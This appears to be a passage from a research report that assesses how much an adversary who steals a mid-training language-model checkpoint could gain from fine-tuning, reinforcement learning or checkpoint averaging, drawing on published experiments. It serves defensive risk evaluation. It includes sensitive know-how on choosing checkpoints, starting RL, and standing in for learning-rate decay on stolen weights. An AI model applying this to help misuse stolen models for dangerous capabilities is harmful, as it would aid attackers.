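Sun and Dredze fine-tuned eight checkpoints of OLMo 1B in two ways. The first used 6,000 training examples for each of four tasks: summarising news, writing questions, recognising paraphrases, and the sentence-inference task described earlier, from the MNLI dataset. The second gave each checkpoint general training in following instructions, after which they tested it on five standard question sets.

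On some tasks, such as HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible continuation of a text, the prompted score rose early in pretraining and fine-tuning added almost nothing. On the others, such as the news summaries, the prompted score stayed flat and fine-tuning added a lot, as on MNLI. The final checkpoint scored 32.7% on MNLI when prompted, about what guessing among three labels would give, and 79.2% after fine-tuning.

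The table gives the average uplift in each group, with Sun and Dredze's 0 to 1 scores multiplied by 100. The averages mix accuracy with a measure of how closely generated text matches a reference.

| Pretraining step | Uplift on tasks learned in pretraining | Uplift on tasks flat under prompting |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.8 | 6.2 |
| 18,000 | 4.8 | 14.9 |
| 342,000 | 0.4 | 28.6 |
| 424,000 | 1.0 | 29.7 |
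| 505,000 | 3.0 | 30.4 |
| 592,000 | 2.7 | 29.7 |
| 738,000 | 2.1 | 26.4 |
| Final | −0.5 | 29.0 |

For tasks on which prompted performance stays flat during pretraining, Sun and Dredze's figures show that the gain from fine-tuning grew almost fivefold over the first 342,000 steps and then levelled off. This contradicts the text of their paper, where they write that earlier checkpoints gain more from fine-tuning than later ones.

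Because the prompted scores in this group barely changed, the uplifts can be converted directly into shares of the gap recovered. Fine-tuning recovered about 21% of the gap to the fine-tuned final model at step 1,000, about 51% at step 18,000, and about 99% at step 342,000, which is less than halfway through the run. A thief who took the model at step 342,000 and fine-tuned it would have had nearly the same performance on these tasks as one who waited for the final model.

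That result comes from one small model with a long training run, and a frontier model may not level off as early. We should expect some levelling off, because the loss falls more and more slowly towards the end of a run. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) reports a similar result for chat. After identical fine-tuning on conversations, models from late checkpoints won nearly half of their comparisons with the model from the final checkpoint. Performance on harder tasks may well level off later, or not before the run ends.

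The figures for the early checkpoints are probably too low. Sun and Dredze trained every checkpoint for three passes over the data, but they note that checkpoints from different stages may need different amounts of training to converge. The earliest checkpoints also did well only when the test questions had the same format as the fine-tuning examples. An adversary would adjust both the amount of training and the format. The results would also vary somewhat if the fine-tuning were repeated, and the study doesn't measure by how much, so the dip at step 738,000 may be only noise.

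Fine-tuning may still improve a model on tasks it already does well. Sun and Dredze found no uplift on HellaSwag, but they tested it after general instruction training, so their result doesn't show what training on HellaSwag questions alone would have achieved. The formulas of Snell and colleagues imply that fine-tuning keeps adding a roughly constant amount after the prompted score has begun to rise. Evaluators should therefore still fine-tune a checkpoint that already does moderately well on a dangerous task.

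Narrow fine-tuning can also damage abilities the adversary needs. Sun and Dredze found that models fine-tuned on classification tasks lost an average of 61% of their score on tasks that required writing text, while models fine-tuned on writing tasks kept their classification scores. A checkpoint fine-tuned to pick the right option in a biology exam may therefore be bad at writing a procedure, in which case its exam score would overstate its usefulness to the adversary. An evaluator should fine-tune on the form of answer the adversary would want.

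Both papers imply that a developer monitoring a model during training has to fine-tune its checkpoints to know whether an adversary could get more out of them. Suppose the developer only prompts each new checkpoint with a dangerous-capability test and gets 25% every month, the same as guessing. The score an adversary could reach by fine-tuning may still be rising, as it did in the invented example between losses of 2.10 and 1.90, and for OLMo 1B on MNLI. It may also be flat, as it roughly was for OLMo 1B on these tasks after step 342,000, when the prompted scores were roughly flat too.

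### Where equal loss does not mean equal gain

Checkpoints with equal loss do not always gain equally from fine-tuning, so an evaluator cannot rely on a curve measured once on small models to estimate the risk of every later checkpoint. Snell and colleagues found an example in their own data. The two versions of OpenLLaMA differ mainly in their training text. When loss was measured on the same web pages, MMLU ability emerged at 2.318 nats in the second version and 2.226 in the first. Better training text therefore shifted the point of emergence by 0.092 nats, which is almost the whole error tolerance of the forecasts.

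Next-token loss can be a poor guide to performance after SFT when models were pretrained in different ways. In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) made 50 variants of a 1B model by changing the training text and the training objective. Some variants learned to fill in missing passages as well as, or instead of, predicting the next token. When the team used next-token loss to predict which of two variants would do better after SFT, they were wrong more than 60% of the time, worse than chance. The variants' prompted scores on answering questions from supplied documents predicted the better one in 70% to 77% of pairs.

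Checkpoints from one run share their objective and most of their data, so the problem is smaller for them than in Zeng and colleagues' experiment. It grows when the developer changes the data partway through. Olmo 3's mid-training more than doubled the 7B model's mathematics average, which a curve fitted to earlier checkpoints could not have predicted. An evaluator therefore needs new fine-tuning runs after a change in the data mixture.

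The learning rate also complicates the comparison, because a mid-run checkpoint's loss has not yet benefited from the smaller steps at the end of training. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that models did better after SFT when the learning rate had never decayed. If so, a mid-run checkpoint would be more dangerous than its loss suggests. *EvoLM* (2025) gives some reason to expect the reverse, because checkpoints taken after 20 and 40 billion tokens of a longer run did worse, on general tests and in mathematics, than models trained to completion on the same numbers of tokens. Both findings could hold, since a model can be worse now and still respond better to further training. Until someone measures both on the same models, it seems wise not to put decayed and undecayed checkpoints on a single curve. Very long pretraining may also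 make a model harder to fine-tune, which is the subject of *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025).

Chance also affects when an ability emerges. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes an experiment with ten training runs at each of several model sizes, identical except for their random starting point. The ability to do a simple repetition task appeared at different times across runs, and in some of the smallest models it never appeared. Larger models acquired it earlier on average. The task was a single artificial example and the models were tiny, so the spread for a realistic task could be much smaller. Still, a developer who finds the emergence point in one run can't assume that a second run with the same recipe will match it exactly.

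The most troubling evidence comes from a larger model, Olmo 3 32B. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested its checkpoints on questions designed to show whether a model works out the answer or copies a superficial pattern. One set used simple additions and subtractions, with examples whose answers ran 1, 2, 3 and so on. The model scored 81% on these after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 82% after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on ordinary tests were stable throughout.

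The swings between checkpoints affected fine-tuning too. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned two Olmo 3 checkpoints on mathematics, one from 4.5 trillion tokens that had done well on their questions and one from 4.9 trillion that had done badly. They then tested both on GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions. The earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% and the later one 29.8%. Further pretraining improved scores on the type of problem used in fine-tuning, but it did not reliably improve how well the training transferred to a different subject. Similarly, in the chat experiment in *Tracing the Representation Geometry*, longer pretraining steadily improved predictions on conversations like those in the fine-tuning data, while predictions on a different set of conversations stopped improving or got slightly worse.

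Snell and colleagues' smooth curve probably holds best when the test resembles the fine-tuning examples. An adversary's examples rarely cover everything they want the model to do, so they depend on the model to generalise to the rest. Testing a single checkpoint could therefore understate the danger by several points if a neighbouring checkpoint generalises better, which is one reason to test more than one.

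### The missing test on a dangerous capability

A limited literature search in October 2026 found no study that fine-tunes successive checkpoints of a single pretraining run on a hazardous subject and measures the resulting skill. All the evidence in this section on how uplift changes during pretraining comes from harmless tasks.

A few studies come close to measuring what fine-tuning gains at each point in pretraining. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned successive Olmo 3 checkpoints on insecure code, but they measured whether the models then gave misaligned answers to everyday questions, not whether they had become better at attacking software. Some checkpoints became more misaligned and others slightly less so. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) varies when safety data enters pretraining, then fine-tunes the models on harmless mathematics to see whether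 the safety training survives. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned on dangerous biology, but they compared models trained on filtered and unfiltered text rather than early and late checkpoints.

The general pattern is likely to carry over to virology and hacking, but the numbers may not. Fine-tuning has revealed abilities that prompting missed in language, mathematics, general knowledge and programming, and there is no obvious reason why these two fields should differ. But dangerous facts may be rare in the pretraining text, so a model may learn them late, or in pieces too scattered for fine-tuning on a few thousand examples to connect. Snell and colleagues also warn that task-specific fine-tuning may work less well when a model has to combine many skills, as an agent does when it carries out a long cyberattack. For such tasks, a curve based on exam questions could predict dangerous capability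 earlier in pretraining than it would actually appear.

A developer with its own checkpoints could fill much of this gap without publishing anything hazardous. It could fine-tune five or six checkpoints from one run on dangerous-capability data that it keeps secured, using two or three data sizes. It could then repeat the experiment with a harmless subject that is equally rare in the training text. If both curves bent at about the same loss, the developer could use the harmless subject as the routine test for later models.

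## Estimating what reinforcement learning gains at each point in pretraining

An adversary who can recognise a working result but can't write many worked solutions may do better with RL than with SFT. Three studies measure how the gain from RL depends on pretraining. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) applied RL to checkpoints of a small language model learning mathematics. Shen and colleagues did the same with their chess models. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) used artificial arithmetic problems. None of the models had more than 4 billion weights. The first two studies seem to disagree about whether RL is worth trying on an early checkpoint.

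### Why RL needs a model that sometimes succeeds

In RL with checkable answers, the model writes several attempts at each problem and a program scores them, for example by comparing the final number with the known answer. All three studies used a method called GRPO, which rates each attempt against the others at the same problem:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the attempt's reward, and the mean and standard deviation come from the whole group of attempts. Training makes attempts with a positive A more likely and attempts with a negative A less likely. If one attempt in eight succeeds and earns a reward of 1, its A is about 2.6, and each failure's A is about −0.4. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that problem.

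A model that solves a problem in 2% of attempts has a 15% chance of at least one success in a group of 8 attempts, and a 48% chance in a group of 32. At a success rate of 0.1%, even 32 attempts give only a 3% chance. However, when a model averages 2% across many problems, its success rate usually varies widely between them. It may solve a few fairly often and most of them never, and those few are enough for RL to start.

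Partial credit can also get RL started. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes training a model to write programs that a computer can prove correct. The average reward rose from 0.022 to 0.581, but programs that compiled and failed the proof earned some credit, so the rise alone doesn't show that the model got better at writing provably correct programs. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) gives more direct evidence from a 0.8B model trained to answer questions with a search tool under each of three rewards. The reward that counted only exact answers produced the worst model with every random seed, even when the test also counted only exact answers. An evaluator who tries only an all-or-nothing reward may therefore underestimate what an adversary could achieve.

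### Early RL on school mathematics

Bansal and colleagues pretrained a 1B model on 50 billion tokens, about 20% of them mathematics. They then trained its checkpoints on problems modelled on GSM8K, using RL alone, SFT alone, or SFT followed by RL. Each run continued until the score stopped improving. SFT used one worked solution per problem, while RL used only the final answer and added a small reward for correct formatting.

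At 4 billion tokens, 8% of the way through pretraining, RL raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%. The 2% is a fair baseline because the team included eight solved examples in the prompt when testing checkpoints that had not been fine-tuned. By 10 billion tokens, RL alone beat SFT alone on pass@1 and roughly matched SFT followed by RL, even though the model saw no worked solutions during RL.

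An adversary with many worked solutions would still want to train on them. When Bansal and colleagues ran SFT on all of the roughly 23 solutions available per problem, it beat RL on pass@8 and pass@32, and SFT followed by RL had the best pass@1. RL raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when applied directly to a checkpoint, but after SFT it raised pass@1 and slightly lowered pass@32. An adversary who can easily check many attempts, for example by running the code the model writes, may therefore gain little from adding RL after SFT.

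On six tests outside mathematics, SFT lowered the average score by 4 to 8 points, while RL left it almost unchanged. Since a real attack usually requires several abilities, a checkpoint trained by RL could be more useful to an attacker than its score on the trained task suggests.

RL on the earliest checkpoints was unreliable. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some runs failed, depending on the random seed, which determines details such as which attempts the model samples. By 10 billion tokens, this problem had disappeared. Bansal and colleagues report the scores of the successful runs, so an adversary might have to try several seeds to reach the 18%. In the failed run they describe, the reward on the training problems looked almost identical to that of the successful run, but the reward on held-out problems stalled at 10%, which the model earned for formatting alone, and pass@32 on GSM8K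 fell.

A single failed run on an early checkpoint is therefore weak evidence that RL can't work. The paper doesn't report what share of seeds failed. If one seed in three worked, there would still be a 13% chance that five runs all failed. The adversary needs only one successful run and can identify it by testing the resulting models on problems kept out of training.

More attempts per problem may not help much. In a separate trial on OLMo 2 1B, the team trained on problems that the model had solved in at most 8 of 64 attempts. Groups of 64 attempts led to about the same final scores as groups of 5, and the smaller groups used much less compute to reach them.

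Results were weaker on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. RL improved the 1B checkpoints, but they stayed behind those that had received SFT first. Bansal and colleagues tried a 4B model pretrained on the same text, which scored higher both before and after RL but gained no more from it. They also added 10 billion tokens of text heavy in mathematics and reasoning to the 1B model's pretraining. This substantially increased the gain from RL, and RL alone then matched SFT alone. The added text included over a billion tokens of solutions to problems in the style of MATH, so some of the benefit may have come from its resemblance to the test.

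The amount of text on the dangerous subject may therefore matter more to a security estimate than the size of the model. A developer who adds a large collection of biology papers halfway through a run should expect RL to gain more from later checkpoints, even if general scores hardly change.

### Predicting the result from pass@k

Repeating RL on every checkpoint takes a lot of compute, so a forecast that needs little compute would be useful. Bansal and colleagues compared each checkpoint's pass@k before and after RL. Checkpoints that scored higher before RL generally scored higher after it on both GSM8K and MATH. The MATH comparison included the 4B model and the model trained on extra mathematics text. The researchers suggest using pass@k before RL as a quick indicator of whether RL will help.

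Pass@k makes sense as a predictor because it measures how often a group of k attempts contains at least one success. A checkpoint with a pass@1 of 2% might have a pass@32 of 3% if it solves the same few problems every time, or nearly 50% if its successes are spread evenly across problems. In the second case, RL has successes to learn from on far more problems.

The evidence supports using pass@k to rank checkpoints, but it doesn't provide a formula for the score after RL or a threshold below which RL is harmless. Later checkpoints are better at almost everything, so many other measures of progress would also rise with the score after RL. The comparison also leaves out the failed seeds.

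A pass@k of zero may only mean that the evaluator made too few attempts. If a model succeeds on 0.1% of attempts, an evaluator needs about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. On multiple-choice tests, pass@k can instead be misleadingly high. Random guessing among four options gives a pass@32 of over 99.9%, so a checkpoint with no relevant ability would look ready for RL. The questions should require a written answer that the model is unlikely to guess.

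### The chess scaling law

Shen and colleagues applied RL to 36 chess checkpoints with 20 million to 680 million weights. Each one first went through SFT on examples of move-by-move analysis. During RL, the model earned a reward of 1 only if it found every correct move in a puzzle. The team then fitted a formula for the share of puzzles solved after RL:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

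L is the pretraining loss, N is the number of weights and T is the number of pretraining tokens. C is the computing spent on RL, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount, 10²⁰ operations. The first term, f(L), is the score at that reference amount, which rises as the loss falls. The second term adds g(N, T) for every tenfold increase in RL computing. The two functions are

f(L) = a + b × exp(−cL)

g(N, T) = d + e × log₁₀ T + h × log₁₀ N

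where the letters a to e and h are fitted constants. In these fits, a tenfold increase in pretraining tokens added nearly 2 points to the gain from each tenfold increase in RL computing. Longer pretraining therefore gave the model a better starting point and also made it learn faster during RL.

Shen and colleagues also fitted a curve for the score after SFT but before RL. Combining it with f(L) gives these values for puzzles of intermediate difficulty at three example losses.

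| Pretraining loss | Solved after SFT | Solved after SFT and 10²⁰ operations of RL | Gain from RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 4% | 9% | 5 points |
| 0.55 | 6% | 14% | 8 points |
| 0.50 | 10% | 24% | 14 points |

The formula predicted the scores of runs left out of the fit with a typical error of 1 to 2 points. When the team left out every run of the largest model, the error for that model rose to about 5 points. An evaluator who extrapolates from small models to a much larger one should expect an even larger error. The straight line in log C is also only a local approximation, because scores eventually level off.

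The team concludes that RL from weakly pretrained checkpoints gains little. Much of the evidence comes from experiments that divided a fixed amount of compute between pretraining and RL. When the total was small, the best results came from using almost all of it for pretraining. For the model with 20 million weights, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the total grew. A thief with an early checkpoint faces the same choice, and these results favour further pretraining before RL, provided the thief has suitable text.

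RL can take far more GPU time than an operation count suggests. Shen and colleagues estimate that it takes about 10 operations per weight for each token the model writes, compared with 6 per token in pretraining. At the realistic chip speed used earlier for pricing, 2,000 steps on a model with 50 million weights should take about 4 GPU-hours, even if every attempt ran to its maximum length. The actual runs took about 160 GPU-hours. Small models use large chips inefficiently, so the ratio of actual to estimated time should be lower for a frontier model, but an evaluator should still price RL from measured runs.

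### Why the two studies differ on early starts

Bansal and colleagues found a large early gain and Shen and colleagues a small one, but they were not measuring the same thing.

| | Bansal and colleagues | Shen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | School and competition mathematics | Chess puzzles |
| Pretraining text | Mixed text, about 20% mathematics | Records of human games |
| Training before RL | None, or SFT | Always SFT |
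| Reward | Correct final answer, plus a little for format | Every move correct |
| Length of RL | Until scores stop improving | Limited by a computing budget |
| Main comparison | Same checkpoint before RL, or after SFT | Other uses of the same computing |

The last two rows probably explain much of the disagreement. A rise from 2% to 18% is a large gain for someone who has only that checkpoint, but it would be a poor use of compute if spending the same amount on further pretraining led to a much higher score. An adversary who can't continue pretraining should care only about the gain over the checkpoint.

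The chess reward is also harder to earn. A model that finds each correct move 30% of the time solves a three-move puzzle in about 3% of attempts, so most groups of eight attempts contain no success. Math problems have several steps too, but their reward depended only on the final answer, which a model can get right despite a mistake in its reasoning.

The difference may come from the type of pretraining text. Mathematical text often includes worked solutions, so a mathematics checkpoint may already have learned to reason in steps before RL began, whereas game records contain moves without explanations. Neither study tests this possibility. The amount of relevant text can't explain the difference, since the chess models were pretrained only on chess.

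The studies also differ in what they count as "early". Shen and colleagues repeated their experiment in mathematics with a 1B model and again found that longer pretraining led to higher scores and faster improvement under RL. But their first checkpoint had seen 10 billion tokens, the point at which Bansal and colleagues no longer had trouble with random seeds. Each checkpoint also received 5 billion tokens of training with a falling learning rate, followed by SFT on about 860,000 examples. The experiment therefore doesn't test RL at 4 billion tokens.

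In both studies, checkpoints that were better before RL also scored higher after it. For a worst-case estimate, the positive result at 4 billion tokens should count for more than the chess result, because it shows that a large early gain is possible. The chess study is not a good enough reason to exempt early checkpoints from RL tests.

### The largest gains come from partial competence

Zhang and colleagues controlled exactly what their models had seen. They pretrained models with 100 million weights on 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems and measured difficulty by the number of arithmetic operations. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right.

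In one experiment, pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. RL raised pass@1 on these problems but not pass@128, which was already near its maximum. On harder problems, RL raised pass@128 by up to 42 points, with the most consistent gains when the RL training problems had 11 to 14 operations, which the model could solve only occasionally. When they had 17 to 20 operations, the model almost never succeeded and the reward stalled. An adversary would choose problems that the checkpoint can solve only occasionally, so an evaluator who uses the same problems for every checkpoint may underestimate how much RL can improve the early ones.

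A second experiment varied how much pretraining data came from an unfamiliar setting. Most pretraining problems were about animals in zoos. A small share were about teachers and schools, and these had only two operations each. RL then used equal numbers of problems from both settings, with up to 20 operations each.

| Share of pretraining on school problems | Result of RL on school problems |
|---|---|
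| 0% | Failed to transfer |
| 0.1% | Failed to transfer |
| 1% | Worked, even at 20 operations |
| 10% | Worked |

With enough exposure, pass@128 rose by up to 60 points. But 1% is not a general threshold. In another version, 0.1% exposure was enough for substantial transfer because the school problems covered the full range of difficulty, and RL on zoo problems alone improved performance on school problems.

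The gain from RL can also shrink as pretraining improves. When Zhang and colleagues increased the share of harder problems in pretraining, scores after RL kept rising, but the gain from RL was largest when harder problems made up 20% of the text. At that share, RL added more than 22 points in pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations. Similarly, the larger models in the chess study soon approached the maximum score on the easiest puzzles, and further RL added little. A smaller gain from RL late in a pretraining run therefore doesn't mean that the danger is falling.

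Further pretraining on well-chosen problems can prepare a weak checkpoint for RL. With the same total compute, Zhang and colleagues' models scored 10.8 points higher on the hardest problems when they combined this pretraining with RL than when they used RL alone. It is less clear whether this holds for realistic tasks. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes a software-repair model that gained a two-point lead from such training and kept it through 20 steps of RL, but the run was too short to show whether RL had added more.

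### What carries over to dangerous tasks

The mathematics results probably overstate how early in pretraining RL would start to work on a subject such as virology. About a fifth of Bansal and colleagues' pretraining text was mathematics, and few developers would devote a comparable share to any dangerous subject. RL is also an inefficient way to teach a model facts, because a reward indicates only how well an attempt did. If the model has never read about a laboratory technique, it will rarely guess the details correctly, and the adversary will need SFT or further pretraining to teach it those details.

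A small share of a very large training set can still be a lot of text. If 0.01% of a 10-trillion-token run concerns virology, that is a billion tokens. The share is far below the 1% in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, but the amount is ten times what their model was trained on about schools. They didn't test whether the share or the absolute amount matters, so an evaluator can't use 1% as a safe limit.

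The reward is the other main difference. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL, explains that a program can score an answer easily and consistently only if the task has a result that the program can check. Some hacking tasks have such a result, since a program can test whether an exploit works. Biology exams do too, but a real laboratory procedure may take weeks to test, and an adversary can't try thousands of variants. We should therefore expect the mathematics results to carry over better to hacking than to laboratory work.

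RL is still possible when a task has no automatic check. Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 with a mixture of checkable rewards and scores from another language model acting as a judge. An adversary could use an open-weight model as a judge, or break a long task into parts that a program can check. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, rewarding correct intermediate steps as well as the final answer raised pass@1 on harder problems by 4 to 5 points. A judge that is weak in the subject will also reward plausible mistakes, so scores from the judge used in training are poor evidence of real capability.

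The RL attack on gpt-oss shows that a well-resourced team can apply RL to dangerous subjects, but the attack started from a nearly finished model, so evaluators have to combine it with other evidence to estimate the gain for an earlier checkpoint. If the checkpoint sometimes succeeds at a hacking task that can be checked automatically, a large gain from RL is plausible even early in pretraining. If it never succeeds at a biology task in thousands of attempts, RL alone will probably add little, though a short period of training on the right text could change that.

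## Choosing which checkpoints to test

Fine-tuning every checkpoint of a run with both SFT and RL would take too much compute, so an evaluator has to pick a few. The newest is the obvious first choice because scores after fine-tuning mostly rise as pretraining continues. But in some experiments, an older checkpoint did better than the final one after the same fine-tuning. A light test can also underrate a checkpoint from the middle of a run.

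### When an older checkpoint does better

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues coined the term "catastrophic overtraining" for cases where longer pretraining makes a model worse after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned public checkpoints of OLMo-1B, OLMo-2-7B and Amber-7B on two instruction-following datasets. For each checkpoint they tried several learning rates and kept the one that worked best on the fine-tuning task. They then tested the models on that task and on ten general benchmarks.

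Before fine-tuning, OLMo-1B kept improving up to its last checkpoint, at 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations, that checkpoint scored up to 3% lower on chat and about 2% lower on school science questions than the checkpoint from 2.3 trillion tokens. It performed at the level of the checkpoint from 1.5 trillion tokens. Someone who stole OLMo-1B to fine-tune it this way would therefore have done slightly better with the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint, from about three quarters of the way through the run.

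The decline began at about 2.5 trillion tokens, or roughly 2,500 per weight. The team saw no such decline in OLMo-7B models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 per weight. If the threshold grew in proportion to model size, a 7B model would reach it at about 17 trillion tokens and a 32B model at 80 trillion, but nobody has tested that assumption.

The loss from overtraining is small compared with the usual gain from more training. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, fine-tuned five checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B on the same 220,000 mathematics examples. After fine-tuning, the GSM8K score was 45.1 for a checkpoint a third of the way through pretraining, 60.4 for one at the end of pretraining and 75.5 for one at the end of mid-training. Each step added about 15 points, whereas OLMo-1B lost only two or three points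 to overtraining. The comparison is rough because the tests and models differ, but a thief who took an early copy to avoid overtraining would usually lose far more capability than they gained.

Overtraining also tends to damage abilities other than the one the adversary is training. *EvoLM*, a study of more than 100 small models, includes two 1B models pretrained on 160 and 320 billion tokens, then given the same further pretraining, SFT and RL in mathematics. The longer pretraining raised the mathematics score from 17.5% to 20.1% but lowered pass@16 on other reasoning tasks from 64.9% to 62.6%. An adversary who wants a model to answer narrow questions about one dangerous subject should therefore still prefer the late checkpoint. Overtraining is a greater drawback for an adversary who needs an agent with many skills, such as for a long cyberattack.

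### Sensitivity to changes in the weights

Springer and colleagues attribute overtraining to a model's growing sensitivity to any change in its weights. They pretrained models with 15 to 90 million weights on between 4 and 128 billion tokens and added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise raised its prediction error. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had a similar effect. Early in pretraining, the model improves faster than its sensitivity grows, and overtraining begins when this reverses.

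Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, express the damage as an approximate formula:

increase in pretraining loss ≈ ½ × d² × s

Here d is the distance that fine-tuning moves the weights, and s is the sharpness, or how steeply the loss curves upwards in that direction. If s doubles, the same fine-tuning does twice the damage. To keep the damage the same, an adversary would have to move the weights about 30% less. The approximation holds only for small moves.

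A lower fine-tuning learning rate can limit the damage, though the model may also learn less. When Springer and colleagues fine-tuned small models using the best rate for each checkpoint, longer pretraining did not harm performance on the mathematics and code tasks the models were fine-tuned for, but it still harmed performance on two small classification tasks.

The public OLMo-1B checkpoints can't show whether the number of tokens or the falling learning rate causes the sensitivity, because the two changed together. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) attributes it mostly to the learning rate. The paper examines SmolLM3-3B and Apertus 8B, two models whose developers kept the rate constant for most of the run and lowered it at the end. Sharpness stayed flat during the constant phase and rose steeply once the rate began to fall. In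 SmolLM3, the general ability lost to a fixed amount of fine-tuning jumped at the same point. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this is a correlation, and that they studied mostly models of 1 to 3 billion weights.

Watts and colleagues ran a cleaner test, training models with 60 million weights on the same 192 billion tokens and changing only the length of the learning-rate decay. A decay over the last 5% of the run led to less forgetting than one over the last 20%, although the longer decay gave the better base model. The number of tokens may matter too. When the team trained separate models on 4 to 192 billion tokens, each with a complete decay, the longer-trained ones still forgot more. But the longer runs also spent more steps at a low learning rate, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the two causes.

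Developers can reduce the effect. Watts and colleagues took OLMo 2 1B after 4 trillion tokens and mid-trained it on 50 billion more with a method that penalises sharpness, which reduced forgetting after mathematics fine-tuning by 31% compared with ordinary mid-training. If a developer uses such a method, an adversary who fine-tunes the model also benefits, so there is even less reason to expect an older checkpoint to be more dangerous than a later one.

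All these studies measured forgetting on general tests or as average prediction error. They don't show whether fine-tuning erases rare technical facts, the loss that would matter most to someone seeking biological knowledge.

### Why a mid-run checkpoint can look too weak

EvoLM compared two ways of obtaining a 1B model trained on 20 or 40 billion tokens. One was to plan a run of that length and complete its learning-rate decay. The other was to take a checkpoint at that point from a run planned for 160 billion tokens. The researchers then gave every model one pass of supervised fine-tuning on 100,000 mathematics examples and tested it on the two easiest levels of MATH.

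| Model | General tests before SFT | Level 1, one attempt | Level 1, pass@16 | Level 2, one attempt | Level 2, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20B tokens, complete run | 46.4% | 2.8% | 17.9% | 3.4% | 15.1% |
| 20B tokens, checkpoint of longer run | 46.1% | 2.5% | 11.4% | 1.9% | 12.6% |
| 40B tokens, complete run | 49.4% | 3.0% | 18.0% | 3.4% | 14.9% |
| 40B tokens, checkpoint of longer run | 49.1% | 1.4% | 9.4% | 2.7% | 8.7% |

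The checkpoints scored only 0.3 points below the complete runs on general tests, but at 40 billion tokens their pass@16 was little more than half as high. The single-attempt results are too low to be strong evidence, since the difference between 3.0% and 1.4% is only seven of the 437 Level 1 problems. *EvoLM* attributes the gap to the missing decay and to data being repeated only in the complete runs.

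More thorough fine-tuning seems to remove this disadvantage. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues pretrained 1B and 8B models with and without decay and tried a wide range of learning rates in SFT. The table shows how far the models without decay scored above or below the best model with decay.

| Model | Before SFT | After SFT |
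|---|---|---|
| 1B | −1.7 points | +0.3 points |
| 8B | −0.8 points | +1.1 points |
| 1B, 2 trillion tokens | −1.5 points | +0.7 points |
| 8B, with mid-training | −2.1 points | +1.1 points |

The two studies may disagree because they used different amounts of fine-tuning. SFT often ends with a falling learning rate, so a longer and better tuned SFT run may provide much of the benefit of the learning-rate decay that a mid-run checkpoint missed. Nobody has tested this directly, and the two teams also used different test questions. A quick SFT test on a mid-run checkpoint could easily understate the capability a patient adversary would get from it.

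### Supplying the missing decay

An adversary who holds several checkpoints from the same run can imitate the decay without any training, by averaging their weights. *WSM* (2025), a paper on replacing decay with averaging, explains why this works. Suppose a run starts from weights W and makes three updates, u₁, u₂ and u₃, with a checkpoint after each one. The average of the three checkpoints is

W + u₁ + ⅔u₂ + ⅓u₃

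The later updates count for less, as they would have if the learning rate had been falling.

ByteDance's Seed team tested checkpoint averaging on large models in *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025). For a model with 100 billion weights that uses 10 billion per token, averaging raised the score on a programming test from 54.3 to 61.6. The team also continued training a smaller model from its checkpoint at 1.4 trillion tokens, once with a constant learning rate and once with decay. The average of the constant-rate checkpoints was better than the decayed model at first and about equal to it after 250 billion more tokens.

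However, a thief would need several checkpoints to average. The team usually averaged ten, and for the 100-billion-weight model the best spacing was about 80 billion tokens, so the ten would span about 720 billion tokens of training. The smaller model scored nearly a point lower when the team averaged only three checkpoints instead of fifteen. After continued pretraining, models that had started from an average did about as well overall as models that had started from the latest single checkpoint, so averaging matters most to a thief who plans little further training.

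Developers also average recent checkpoints to monitor a model's quality during training. According to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), a report on an open model from Nvidia, checking quality with separate decay runs would have used about 16% of the pretraining compute, so the developers averaged checkpoints instead. They found averaging most effective as a substitute for short decays. An evaluator inside a company may well find that such averages already exist.

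A thief with a single checkpoint has to pay for the learning-rate decay. Suppose the decay lasts for 5% of the tokens the model has seen. For a 7B model at 2 trillion tokens, that is 100 billion tokens, or about $9,000 to $13,000 at the prices used earlier. For the half-done run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, it would be about $26 million to $39 million. A shorter decay might be enough. Shen and colleagues used 5 billion tokens for each of their 1B mathematics checkpoints. If the thief continues pretraining on text about the dangerous subject, they can lower the learning rate during that run and get the decay at no extra cost.

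### Moving a fine-tuning update to another checkpoint

An adversary may have prepared an attack on one checkpoint and later obtain a newer one. The training data and software carry over, of course, but Lin and colleagues show that the result of the fine-tuning sometimes does too. Their method subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned weights and adds the difference to another checkpoint:

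new model = new checkpoint + (fine-tuned old checkpoint − old checkpoint)

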